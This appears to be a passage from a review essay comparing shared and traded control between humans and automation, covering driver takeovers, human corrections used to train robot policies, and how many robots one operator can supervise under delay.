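Those experiments measure something narrower than awareness, since a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether the next lane is free. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, cites research suggesting that 7 seconds' warning is enough to resume control safely, but also a finding that drivers can need up to 40 seconds to steady their steering afterwards. Many participants in takeover experiments are not monitoring the car. Van Dintel's played Angry Birds while it drove. Such experiments show how drivers take over after ignoring the driving, which may be harder than taking over when bored but still monitoring.

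Automation can also improve awareness. De Winter and colleagues report that this has happened when drivers had a reason to stay attentive, probably because they no longer had to steer and could look around more. The effect on awareness therefore depends on whether drivers use their freed attention to watch the road or to do something else, and they have little reason to watch the road when the automation is reliable.

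### Do people who keep acting stay aware?

Abbink blames the pitfalls on trading control, which he thinks is the wrong design as long as drivers must be ready to step in. With a haptic wheel, drivers continuously feel which way the automation is steering, and they can correct it without switching it off. He expects this to even out their workload, preserve their skills and help them learn where the automation performs badly. He models this on horse riding, in which horse and rider learn each other's limits through forces and touch. De Winter replies that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people.

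The most direct support for Abbink comes from an experiment that Flemisch and colleagues published in 2008. A simulated sensor failed without warning just before a curve, leaving the drivers to steer alone. Those who had been sharing control stayed in the lane, while all those who had been using the automation went off the road.

De Winter does not dispute this result, but argues that a complete sensor failure will rarely happen at the worst possible moment to a driver who also misunderstands the system's limits and their own responsibility. He adds that investigators examine such events closely, which lets engineers remove the causes. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate crash risk, but a weaker one to using it to test how people respond to a failure, because such a test has to include one.

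A more serious problem is that the experiment does not isolate awareness. The drivers who shared control were already supplying part of the steering when the sensor failed, so they may have stayed in the lane whether or not they understood what had happened. Testing whether awareness or active steering kept them there would require a third group who supervised the automation with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. If that group also stayed in the lane, Abbink's result would support attentive supervision as much as shared control.

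Abbink also cites a 2012 simulator study in which drivers using haptic shared control strayed less from the lane centre than drivers steering manually. They did better than the haptic system with nobody holding the wheel, too. He concludes that driver and automation together outperform either alone. But the system applied only gentle forces, because its designers meant it to assist a driver. De Winter points out that automation built to steer by itself keeps a car in its lane more accurately than people do.

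His own figures on routine driving come partly from a 2017 simulator study by Melman, de Winter and Abbink. On a narrow road, drivers were on average 0.074 metres from the lane centre with haptic steering and 0.087 metres with manual steering, a difference of 13 millimetres. They also drove faster with haptic steering, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at the higher speed would have about 15% more energy. A version of the system that gradually weakened its steering forces above a set speed prevented the increase. The study shows that behavioural adaptation affects shared control too, and that designers can sometimes prevent it. However, neither lane position nor speed measures how much the drivers knew about the automation.

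Drivers may also learn less from the forces on the wheel than Abbink suggests. In the spring model of a shared wheel, the motor's torque falls to zero when the wheel is at the automation's target angle. Drivers who agree with the automation therefore feel almost nothing from the motor, and might not notice if it switched off. De Winter makes a similar point about drivers who follow the intended path closely or grip the wheel lightly. He adds that Volvo's Pilot Assist, a commercial system, needs status lights to show that it is on and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel.

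Petermeijer considers it plausible that physical involvement keeps people engaged but finds little evidence for it. He suggests that after long use, a driver could keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention. Similarly, the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment who thought the robot arm was following them were wrong about who was in charge, even though they were acting throughout.

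The evidence on skill is also inconclusive. De Winter cites motor-learning studies in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. He calls it speculative to claim that sharing control preserves skill better than trading it, but his own suggestion that sharing may be worse in the long run is also speculative. To find out, researchers would need to follow two groups for months or years, with one group agreeing not to use the automation.

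### Is awareness enough to correct a failure?

A driver who notices a wrong movement still has to overcome it. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues had 11 people drive a simulated car through an obstacle course. They say it is challenging to combine driver and automation so that each can cover for the other's faults.

A related simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) is de Winter's main evidence against sharing control in emergencies. The automation was supposed to steer around a pedestrian, but in some trials it did nothing, and in others it steered into oncoming traffic. The researchers compared strong and weak haptic guidance with automation that steered alone while the driver's wheel was disconnected.

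From their results, de Winter calculates how many of 1,000 emergencies would end in a crash if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in the other 1%. The total would be 10 with automation alone, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He adds that automation alone would still cause the fewest crashes if it were right only 75% of the time.

These figures also imply that drivers rarely managed to correct the automation. Automation alone would cause 250 crashes at 75% reliability if it crashed whenever it steered wrongly. Strong guidance caused more than 250 at that reliability but only 55 at 99%. Drivers must therefore have crashed in more than about 85% of the cases in which the wheel pulled them towards traffic, even though they had their hands on the wheel and could feel the pull.

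With weak guidance, the same calculation gives a crash rate of at least 32% when the automation was wrong, a much lower minimum than with strong guidance. But drivers with weak guidance also crashed in about 22% of emergencies in which the automation was right, compared with under 5% for strong guidance. A motor weak enough for the driver to overrule also corrects fewer of the driver's own mistakes, and awareness can't remove that trade-off.

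The experiment makes a less convincing case for trading control in everyday driving. With the wheel disconnected, drivers in the automated condition could not intervene, so they were not supervisors whose awareness might have faded. Their situation was closer to automatic emergency braking than to an hour of supervised motorway driving. Abbink wants to exclude such emergency systems from the debate because they act only at the last moment and no driver relies on them to keep a safe distance. De Winter accuses him of redefining the question to remove a counterexample. Abbink has the better argument about awareness, since a system that acts for a second does not turn the driver into a monitor. But de Winter is right that a person who is involved and paying attention can still perform worse than the machine.

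De Winter also argues that most road deaths result from human error, so keeping drivers involved preserves the main source of danger. Petermeijer objects that the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so people rarely blame a vehicle that works as designed. The share of deaths attributed to human error partly reflects how people assign responsibility, and it does not count the failures that drivers catch.

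### Sharing and trading side by side

Most experiments compare either sharing or trading with manual driving, and few compare sharing and trading directly. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2010 field test by Metcalfe and colleagues and a 2021 driving study by van Dintel and colleagues as examples of direct comparison.

*Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, a 2009 US Army report by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, almost certainly describes the same field test as the 2010 paper, since all five researchers behind that paper took part and the control modes match. Thirteen soldiers sat in a moving armoured vehicle and directed a smaller unmanned one by camera over about 3.3 km of desert roads. In one mode, they teleoperated it. In another, it drove itself and they could teleoperate it when needed, which is exchanged control. In the third, they used a controller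 to move a distant target point while the vehicle planned its own path towards it.

The course included failures that the vehicle could not report. Its laser sensor could detect barrels but not traffic cones, which were too low, and the planned route led into some of them. The soldiers had to spot these cones on the video and steer around them. About once a minute, they also answered questions over headphones that tested their awareness of their surroundings. After each run, they rated their workload and awareness.

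This is a better test of oversight than lane-keeping on an empty road. Abbink and colleagues recommend this kind of evaluation, in which the robot meets conditions outside its design limits. But the soldiers had little chance to become complacent, because they knew they had to avoid obstacles and a run at the top speed of 16 km/h took only about 12 minutes. Moving a distant target is also a looser form of sharing than holding a haptic wheel, because the operator adjusts the goal while the vehicle chooses the path. De Winter and colleagues cite the 2010 paper but do not use its results.

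The driving study began as a master's thesis, which Abbink and Petermeijer supervised. Cruden, the simulator company that supported the work, announced the published article in *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021). Van Dintel had 30 people play their game in a simulated car that drove itself at 100 km/h. At intervals a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, the car beeped and flashed an icon, and the driver had 5 or 7 seconds to change lanes. In the traded condition, drivers had full control as soon as they intervened. In the shared condition, the wheel kept guiding them through the lane change with gentler forces. Each person made ten takeovers in each condition, 600 in all.

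Sharing control led drivers to follow more consistent paths, move out of the stationary vehicle's way earlier and reach lower peak sideways acceleration, but they also passed closer to the vehicle. Van Dintel suggests this was because the guidance always planned a 4-second lane change. A driver who took 2 seconds to respond to a 5-second warning had only 3 seconds left, so the car reached the obstacle before the planned manoeuvre was complete. The forces between driver and motor also conflicted more after short warnings, when drivers needed to turn most sharply. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in how useful or satisfying people found the two systems.

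Reaction times did not differ significantly overall. They averaged 1.98 seconds with sharing and 2.07 seconds with trading after a 5-second warning, and 2.69 and 2.55 seconds after a 7-second warning. There was little reason to expect a difference, because the two conditions were identical until the driver intervened. For the same reason, the crash counts are weak evidence about sharing. Drivers reacted too late and drove through the stationary vehicle four times in the traded condition and once in the shared one. If both conditions were equally dangerous, five crashes would still split at least that unevenly by chance about three times in eight.

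In 45 of the 150 traded takeovers that should have had a 7-second warning, a logging error gave drivers only 5 seconds. Van Dintel moved these to the short-warning group. He also replaced each crash with the average of the same driver's other takeovers, which removed the worst outcomes from the comparison.

The experiment supports shared control as a way to finish a handover, but it does not test whether sharing keeps people aware, because every driver in both conditions had been playing a game until the alarm sounded. All of them traded control first, and half of the takeovers then continued with shared control.

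Two other comparisons looked at which system drivers preferred. Abbink and colleagues describe a test of a haptic accelerator pedal and adaptive cruise control in heavy traffic on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. The cruise control shut off below 40 miles an hour and could not brake hard, so drivers repeatedly had to take over and switch it back on. They preferred the pedal, mainly because these interruptions annoyed them. In a test-track study that Petermeijer reports, the car's planned path passed uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which turned the automation off, while those with shared control corrected the path and felt the wheel push back. The drivers preferred shared control, although most of the annoyance came from the path, which was the same in both cases. Comfort affects oversight indirectly, because people who switch off an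 irritating system lose whatever protection it offers.

### What the debaters agree on

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between trading and sharing control should depend on how complex the environment is. In simple surroundings, such as a motorway, the automation can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take back control, so trading works better. In moderately complex surroundings, it may fail without warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct it faster, so sharing works better. In the most complex surroundings, such as a city centre with mixed traffic, even shared control has to switch off and leave the driver in charge. De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with three curves of performance against complexity, but they describe the curves as hypothetical, and no experiment has measured where they cross.

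Complexity seems to matter mainly because it affects how much time the operator has to take over. A Mercedes-Benz system lets drivers read or work on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and warns them 10 seconds before a takeover. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in that time. Trading control could be safe even on a complicated road if the car could always give such a warning or bring itself to a safe stop. Abbink and colleagues set a similar condition in 2018, writing that trading lets people safely attend to something else if the system can identify every situation that needs a human and report it in time.

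Petermeijer recommends trading control where automation is most reliable. This is in some tension with the "lumberjack" hypothesis, which he also cites. It holds that the better automation performs in routine conditions, the worse the consequences when it fails. Reliable automation gives people fewer reasons to watch and less practice at stepping in. He would therefore require safeguards so that a driver rarely has to rescue the car. Trading is then safe because the car can operate safely without help for a while, whether or not the driver has stayed aware.

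### How far this applies to arms and cleaning robots

Speed is the clearest difference between a car and the shelf-picking arm. In 5 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres, while an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 1.25 metres. An arm that can stop and wait for help does not need a continuously involved operator. The driving evidence is more relevant when the robot cannot detect its own error, or when stopping is harmful, as when the arm is tilting an open jar over a cup.

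The case for sharing control also depends on the haptic wheel, which pushes back against the driver. An ordinary joystick does not, and Abbink and colleagues warn that blending commands in software hides the controller's activity unless the system provides feedback. They also regard blending as giving the robot final authority over steering. Flemisch's 2008 result is therefore weak evidence for an arm that blends commands this way, and the students who misjudged who was controlling their arm better illustrate what can go wrong. A motorised joystick would be more like the haptic wheel, but a shelf task involves movement and rotation in several directions, and an operator may find six forces harder to interpret than one.

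Operators also differ from drivers in what they can do without assistance. Most drivers have years of practice at steering, so they usually know how to respond when they notice a failure. Someone with a motor impairment who uses an assistive arm may see at once that it is heading for the wrong cup but be unable to correct it. Staying aware helps them only if the controls let them stop or redirect the arm with very little input.

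A robot vacuum meets most of Petermeijer's conditions for trading control. It moves slowly, it can stop safely almost anywhere, and most of its mistakes do little harm. But it cannot recognise every situation that needs a person, such as the spilled drink. An owner who steered it for all 100 minutes of cleaning would probably notice the spill, but the vacuum would then save them little time.

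## Correcting a learned robot policy by takeover or by added input

When a robot learns from an operator's correction, the correction may change its behaviour on later runs as well as the current one, including runs that nobody watches. The operator can correct the robot by taking over (exchanged control) or by adding a push or a small offset while it keeps moving (simultaneous control), and the two methods produce different training data.

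### How a learned policy goes wrong

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images into motions. Engineers usually train it by imitation. Someone teleoperates the robot through the task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the motions that went with similar images. A vision-language-action model is a larger policy that also takes written instructions. Many policies produce a short sequence of motions at a time. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each sequence covers 1.5 seconds and the robot switches to a new one every half second.

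Small errors can grow because the training data rarely includes examples of recovering from them. Suppose a robot has to slide its fingers under a book, and they drift 1 cm too high. If the demonstrators always got the height right, the network has no example to follow from there, and its next motion may take the fingers further off. If the robot had a 1% chance of straying at each of 100 steps and could not recover, it would complete only about 37% of runs. If it learned to recover from half of these errors, it would complete about 61%.

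Engineers therefore want examples from the situations the policy itself gets into. They collect these examples by running the policy on the real robot while an operator corrects it.

### Correction by takeover

The usual method goes back to DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the action they would have chosen in each situation, and engineers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset. At each step, a weighted random choice determines whether the robot executes the expert's action or the policy's.

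*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argued that this works badly with human experts. People need to feel the effect of their commands, and a control that only sometimes responds seems to lag, so they may start to overcorrect. In the paper's "human-gated" version, only the operator switches control. The operator watches the robot, takes over when its situation looks unsafe, steers it back to a safe one and returns control to the policy. Only data recorded while the operator is in control is used for training. Engineers then retrain the policy and repeat the process.

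Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each policy started from 10,000 expert actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain imitation. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more of the control. The researchers suspected that the apparent lag had spoiled the expert's input.

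Choosing between the operator and the robot by coin toss at every step amounts to simultaneous control if the steps are short enough, so this result is evidence against one form of it. It is weaker evidence about an operator who holds the robot's arm and immediately feels how it responds. Kelly and colleagues also warn that their method is unsuitable where people cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

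### What takeovers cost

Operators often take over late. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned, and they tended to step in once its progress had stalled. Their corrections were also unreliable. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of how well each action would turn out.

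When the operator takes over late, the recorded data mainly shows a recovery. If the operator steps in after the robot's fingers have hit the spine of the book, the data shows how to back away and try again, but not the slight downward tilt that would have got the fingers under the book the first time. Jiang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on many such recordings may make recovery motions when nothing has gone wrong.

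Switching control can also spoil the data. When an arm is pressing on something, the operator cannot instantly reproduce its force, so the arm may jerk as control changes. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, note that the recording may then include movements the operator did not intend. An operator using a joystick or similar device may also need a short time to adjust before the corrections become accurate.

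Some systems reduce these drawbacks without giving up takeovers. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that stores the last 5 seconds of movement of a robot with a many-jointed hand. The operator can return the robot to a point in that window and start the correction before the error has grown. Rewinding moves only the robot, so it would not undo changes to objects, such as almonds spilled from a scoop. A display shows the operator's pose beside the robot's so that the two can be aligned, and the controller blends their commands during the switch. The training data contains the operator's own command instead of the blend.

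Jiang and colleagues try to help the operator take over earlier. The operator wears a headset that draws the policy's next 1.5 seconds of motion in the real workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger to take control. The policy keeps producing paths during the takeover. The software pairs each rejected path with what the robot did instead, and training makes the robot's actual motion more likely than the rejected path. With five correction episodes per condition, average success across real tasks was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for ordinary human-gated correction. With a pretrained vision-language-action model, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%.

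The earlier takeovers and the new training method both affected that comparison, so it does not isolate the preview's effect. In a separate, more direct comparison of the data, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery motions as policies trained on late ones.

### Pushing the arm while the policy runs

Xu and colleagues avoid the switch. Their robot has a handle near its gripper, and the operator pushes on it while the policy continues to move the arm. The arm behaves like a spring around the policy's planned position, with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre. If nothing else touches the arm, a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, shifts it about 1 cm from the plan. A shift of 10 cm would take 100 newtons. This encourages small corrections, and the operator can feel the arm pulling toward the planned position.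 However, the operator cannot completely override the policy by pushing, so an emergency requires a separate stop.

The operator presses a key on the handle to mark when each correction starts and ends. The system records the policy's command, the operator's offset from it and the contact forces. A second, much smaller network then learns to produce the offset:

motion command = base policy's motion + learned offset.

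The original policy, called the base policy, does not change. It plans about once a second from images and the arm's position. The second network, called a residual policy, runs 50 times a second and also receives force readings. It predicts how far to shift the motion and how hard the robot should press.

The experiments used two tasks that require careful contact. In one, the robot had to slide its fingers under books lying on a shelf, tip them up and push them against the shelf wall until they stood. In the other, it had to thread a thin belt around two pulleys. Xu and colleagues trained a base policy on 150 demonstrations for each task, then collected 50 correction episodes with each method and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

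| | Base policy | Trained on takeovers | Trained on added pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book flipping | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Belt assembly | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The operator used the same handle for takeovers and added input, and both sets of corrections trained the same kind of residual policy. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the kind of correction from that of the device, which few other comparisons do. For takeovers, the software cleared the policy's commands and let the arm go slack so that only the operator moved it. After training on takeovers, the robot sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling its fingers away before the book could stand.

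The book result, 20 successes against 11, is hard to attribute to chance in the trials. The belt result, 14 successes against 8, is weaker, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. A residual policy is also designed to learn offsets, which may favour the corrections that the operator gave as offsets. When Xu and colleagues retrained the whole base policy on old and new data together, success hardly changed on average, whatever kind of correction they used. Adjusting the base policy on the new data alone made it worse.

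Much of the improvement also depended on force readings. A residual policy without them reached the last stage of book flipping in 70% of trials but completed the task in only 35%, because it did not press the book firmly enough against the wall. Giving the residual policy the base policy's planned motion as an input raised success on the book task from 75% to 100%, but cut it from 70% to 25% on the belt task. Xu and colleagues reported the better version for each task, so the headline figures may be somewhat optimistic.

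More rounds of correction did not help. In one test on the book task, the operator corrected 20 episodes and then continued in batches of ten, with the residual policy updated after each batch. The operator had to make increasingly large corrections, and the final policy failed every time by inserting the fingers too high. Collecting all 50 episodes from the unchanged base policy gave the 100% result.

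### Combining takeovers with trial and error

Takeovers work much better when the robot also learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robots by reinforcement learning, in which a policy changes to earn more reward. A classifier gives a reward only when it detects from camera images that the task is complete. When the robot is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in all directions.

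The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer motherboard, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. The robot succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most of them. Imitation policies averaged 49.7% and took nearly twice as long per run. For all but two tasks, these policies were human-gated, so they also learned from takeovers, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. The difference on those tasks therefore came from how the robot learned from the takeovers.

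Reinforcement learning makes flawed corrections less harmful because the robot can discover that another action works better. However, the robot still needed an operator for some tasks. When it trained without takeovers, but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task and never on the dashboard task, though it learned to flip the object every time.

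Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If the operator repeatedly completes the task for the robot, the learning software overestimates how promising the earlier situations were. In their system, the share of time under human control fell to zero during training, but it did not fall consistently for the human-gated policies.

Luo's timing-belt task comes from the same set of assembly challenges as Xu's belt task, but the 100% and 70% results are not comparable. Luo's robot used two arms, had to pick up a loose belt and operate a tensioner, and trained for 6 hours. Xu's used one arm and started with the belt in its gripper.

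The company Physical Intelligence combined takeovers with the robot's own attempts on a larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. A second network estimates how many steps remain until success. The training software uses these estimates to label each action as good or bad, except that it labels every human correction as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. The figures in *Q-OIL* give reason to doubt that assumption, at least for operators with ordinary teleoperation experience.

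For box assembly, each of two rounds of data collection included 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with interventions, and the number of boxes per hour doubled. Because the rounds mixed both kinds of trial, the result doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed. In a separate test, the robot often made the mistake of folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 autonomous trials raised success to 97% without any interventions.

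Amin and colleagues call intervening "a disruptive event" and use it mainly to fix large mistakes, leaving subtler qualities such as speed to trial and error. A push on a handle could in principle correct some subtler faults, but their experiments did not include that option.

### Blending during the correction

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares takeovers with a form of added input that needs no handle on the arm. When the operator intervenes, the controller blends their command with the policy's. The policy keeps more weight if the two commands point in similar directions, if the current scene resembles its training data, and if the operator pushes gently. The controller calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation.

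The formula gives the operator more control than the word "blending" suggests. If the policy's confidence is 0.9 and the operator pushes the stick 30% of the way in the same direction as the policy's motion, the policy keeps about 64% of the weight once the controller has finished smoothing the change. If the operator pushes 80% of the way, or pushes lightly in the opposite direction, the policy's share falls below 0.1%. The operator therefore nearly takes over whenever they clearly disagree with the policy, which also avoids most cases of the averaging failure.

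On two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag, the policies trained on blended corrections succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than those trained on takeovers. They also did better on two of three simulated tasks. The jumps in the command at the start and end of a correction were 57% smaller with blending, even though the takeover version had the same smoothing at the start.

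Two of the paper's authors gave these corrections, and they necessarily knew which method they were using. In a further study, 14 novices collected data faster with blending but did not rate the experience differently. Training on the novices' data gave better results with blending in three of four conditions, though both methods produced smaller improvements than they had with the experts. The advantage of added input seems real but may depend on the operator's skill.

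### When each kind of correction works better

Added input works best when the policy is already doing roughly the right thing. An operator who wants the robot's fingers 1 cm lower can push them down and leave the rest of the motion alone. Xu and colleagues recommend using added input only when the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time, because a small offset cannot correct a policy that rarely gets near its goal.

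Luo and colleagues also tested a method that learned offsets by trial and error, without human corrections. It succeeded 97% of the time on object flipping but failed completely on the memory card and dashboard tasks. Imitation with the same number of demonstrations succeeded 35% of the time on the dashboard task.

Takeover is better when the policy has chosen the wrong object, is stuck or is heading for a collision, because the operator would have to work against the policy if it kept running. Takeover also suits problems with several separate solutions, where a simple residual policy may again fail by averaging them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their network may struggle with such tasks.

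An operator who pushes a handle has to stand within reach of the robot, and *PAKT* (2026) notes that their hands can block an external camera's view. A robot that estimates force only from its joints cannot tell the operator's push from contact with an object, which is one reason to add a separate force sensor. Remote operators can instead add input through a joystick. In *Assistron* (2026), the joystick command guides a vision-language-action model as it generates motion, without retraining the model. The added input helps with the current task but does not by itself correct the policy for later ones.

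The way an operator gives a correction need not determine how the robot learns from it. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator takes over fully, and the robot learns by training a residual policy on top of an unchanged base policy. The residual initially adds nothing, so the robot starts out behaving as it did before. An engineer could use this arrangement when the faults are too large to correct with a gentle push but retraining the base policy would be expensive or risky.

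The input device can matter as much as the correction method. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that virtual-reality controllers tire operators on tasks that require millimetre accuracy, and that keyboards make fine corrections unintuitive because keys don't register how hard they are pressed. Comparing takeover on a keyboard with pushing on a handle would therefore partly measure the difference between the devices. The same paper also found that recording short corrections took much less time than recording complete demonstrations.

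### What corrections reveal about the policy's faults

An operator who takes over learns roughly where the policy fails, but no longer sees what it would have done next. The headset of Jiang and colleagues restores this information by continuing to show the policy's planned path. The operator can then wait until the plan looks right before returning control, which makes the return less risky.

With added input, the operator feels the disagreement, and the data include its size and direction. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) analysed corrections to a seven-joint robot arm. Two directions of combined joint movement accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections for inserting a marker and stacking cups, while stacking trays needed three. This could be a sign that the policy has a few consistent faults, such as approaching from the wrong height, rather than a general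 lack of skill.

The timing of corrections is also informative, especially the moments just before them, when the fault is developing. The same researchers trained software to recognise when the policy needed help. A version trained on moments during corrections never activated in ten autonomous runs, apparently because the robot alone did not reach the situations that the operator's pushes had created. A version trained on the moments just before corrections activated in all ten. However, it detected only 17 of 36 correction starts in held-out data for the marker task, so it could not replace a watching operator.

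Those earlier moments are useful as warnings but are poor examples for the robot to copy. When Xu and colleagues gave them extra weight in training, the robot did worse, because the recordings showed it heading into trouble before any correction had begun. The robot did best when they gave extra weight to the moments just after the operator began to push.

Operators also differ in what they regard as a fault. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang up a mug. In the first round, one had control for 34.6% of the time and the other two for about 16% each. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%.

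Such a fall suggests that the policy improved, but it could also mean that an operator had become more tolerant or less attentive. Success during supervised runs is no better a measure, because a timely correction turns a failure into a success. Luo and colleagues make this point about their human-gated policies, whose true success rate was probably lower than the training curves suggested. Measuring what the robot can do alone requires running it without corrections and counting the failures.

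## How many robots one operator can oversee, and at what delay

How long a robot can work without a correction also limits how many robots one operator can look after. The main practical argument for exchanged control is that it frees the operator's attention between turns, whereas simultaneous control requires it continuously.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe the freed attention with two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can manage:

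fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

The number of robots one operator can manage, called the fan-out, is NT/IT + 1, where NT (neglect time) is how long a robot can work alone and IT (interaction time) is how long the operator then spends helping it. While one robot works alone, the operator has time for NT/IT interactions with others, and the 1 counts the first robot. For example, if a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can manage ten. Under continuous simultaneous control, NT is 0, so the fan-out is 1. The shelf-picking arm stops when its operator lets go of the joystick, so it is safe to leave alone but does no work during that time.

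Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines robot attention demand as the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up, or IT / (IT + NT). It is 10% in the example, and fan-out is 1 divided by it. The operator could use the other 90% for tasks other than overseeing more robots, such as looking for victims in a search-and-rescue mission.

Neglect time depends partly on the operator's standard, since someone who accepts slower progress can leave a robot alone for longer. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach its next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its goal. They also found that people step in sooner when they distrust a robot, regardless of what it can do. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead use activity time, which is how long a robot can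 act effectively before it needs a new command. The difference matters for oversight because a robot may still be working effectively at a job that nobody would want it to do unwatched.

### Why ten robots are too many

Crandall and colleagues call the estimate an upper bound. In the ten-robot example, each robot needs 1 minute of help in every 10, so ten robots take up all of the operator's time. The operator can keep up only by never pausing, and only if the requests arrive exactly a minute apart.

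In practice, requests coincide. Suppose that each robot still works for 9 minutes on average but is equally likely to need help at any moment, and that the 1-minute interactions vary in length in the same random way. A standard queueing calculation then gives the following:

| | Ten robots | Five robots |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's workload if no robot ever waits | 100% | 50% |
| Operator's workload with random requests | 83% | 48% |
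| Average wait for help | 2.0 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Robots working at any moment | 7.5 | 4.3 |

Doubling the team adds only about three working robots and makes the wait nearly four times as long. An operator overseeing ten robots is still idle when none of them needs help, but those moments come at unpredictable times.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator in the example is well below that level with five robots and above it with ten.

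The operator also has to understand each new scene. If this adds 30 seconds to the original minute, IT rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls from 10 to 7. Olsen and Goodrich think this step probably limits fan-out more than any other, regardless of what the robots can do. An operator who switches to another robot's front camera sees what is ahead of it, but has to remember or search for what is beside and behind it. A display that keeps this information visible should shorten the step.

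Either the operator or the software must also decide which robot gets help next. Software can show the robots in strict rotation, which takes no effort from the operator but may leave an urgent case until last. It can instead rank them by apparent need, but a robot with a broken wheel may stay at the top of the list even when it would be best to abandon it. Letting the operator choose from an overview avoids both problems, but choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows.

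Crandall and colleagues consider a team of different robots feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A robot that can work alone for only 3 minutes could therefore be teamed with at most three robots that need a minute of attention each, even if each of those could work alone for 9 minutes. The rule seems stricter than necessary, since the operator could return to the first robot more often than to the others.

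Cummings and Mitchell put waiting into the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1,

where WT is the time a robot waits before the operator attends to it. The wait itself depends on the size of the team. With the 2-minute wait of the ten-robot example, the formula gives 4. With the 31-second wait for five robots it gives about 7. The estimate and the team size agree at about six robots, if queues are the only cause of waiting.

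In their experiment, queues caused less than half of the drones' waiting time. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour missions, with one of four levels of software support. The researchers also counted waiting when a drone needed attention but the operator was not acting on it or on anything else. This made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones, and they attributed it to lost situation awareness. The software recorded only what operators did with the controls, so some of this time may have been spent thinking.

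Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They focused so much on smoothing out future workload that they neglected drones that already needed help. Only three people used each version. Everyone had four drones, so the percentages come from the formula, not from tests with more drones. They are still a good reason to treat NT/IT + 1 as an upper limit.

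### What delay does to control

Olsen and Goodrich observe that a slow connection affects a robot much as an inattentive operator does, because in both cases the robot goes for a while without new input. Continuous joint control works badly with such gaps. For example, if commands and video together take 4 seconds for the round trip and the gripper moves at 10 cm per second, an operator who releases the joystick on seeing the gripper reach the jar will stop it 40 cm past the jar.

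Trying to correct the error continuously can make it grow. A simple model of an operator steering towards a target is

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T),

where x is the distance from the target, T is the round-trip delay, and k is how strongly the operator reacts to the distance on the screen. The error dies away only if k · T is less than π/2, about 1.57. Above that value, the gripper swings past the target by more each time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an operator who sees a 10 cm error can safely command up to about 52 cm per second. With 4 seconds, the limit is about 4 cm per second.

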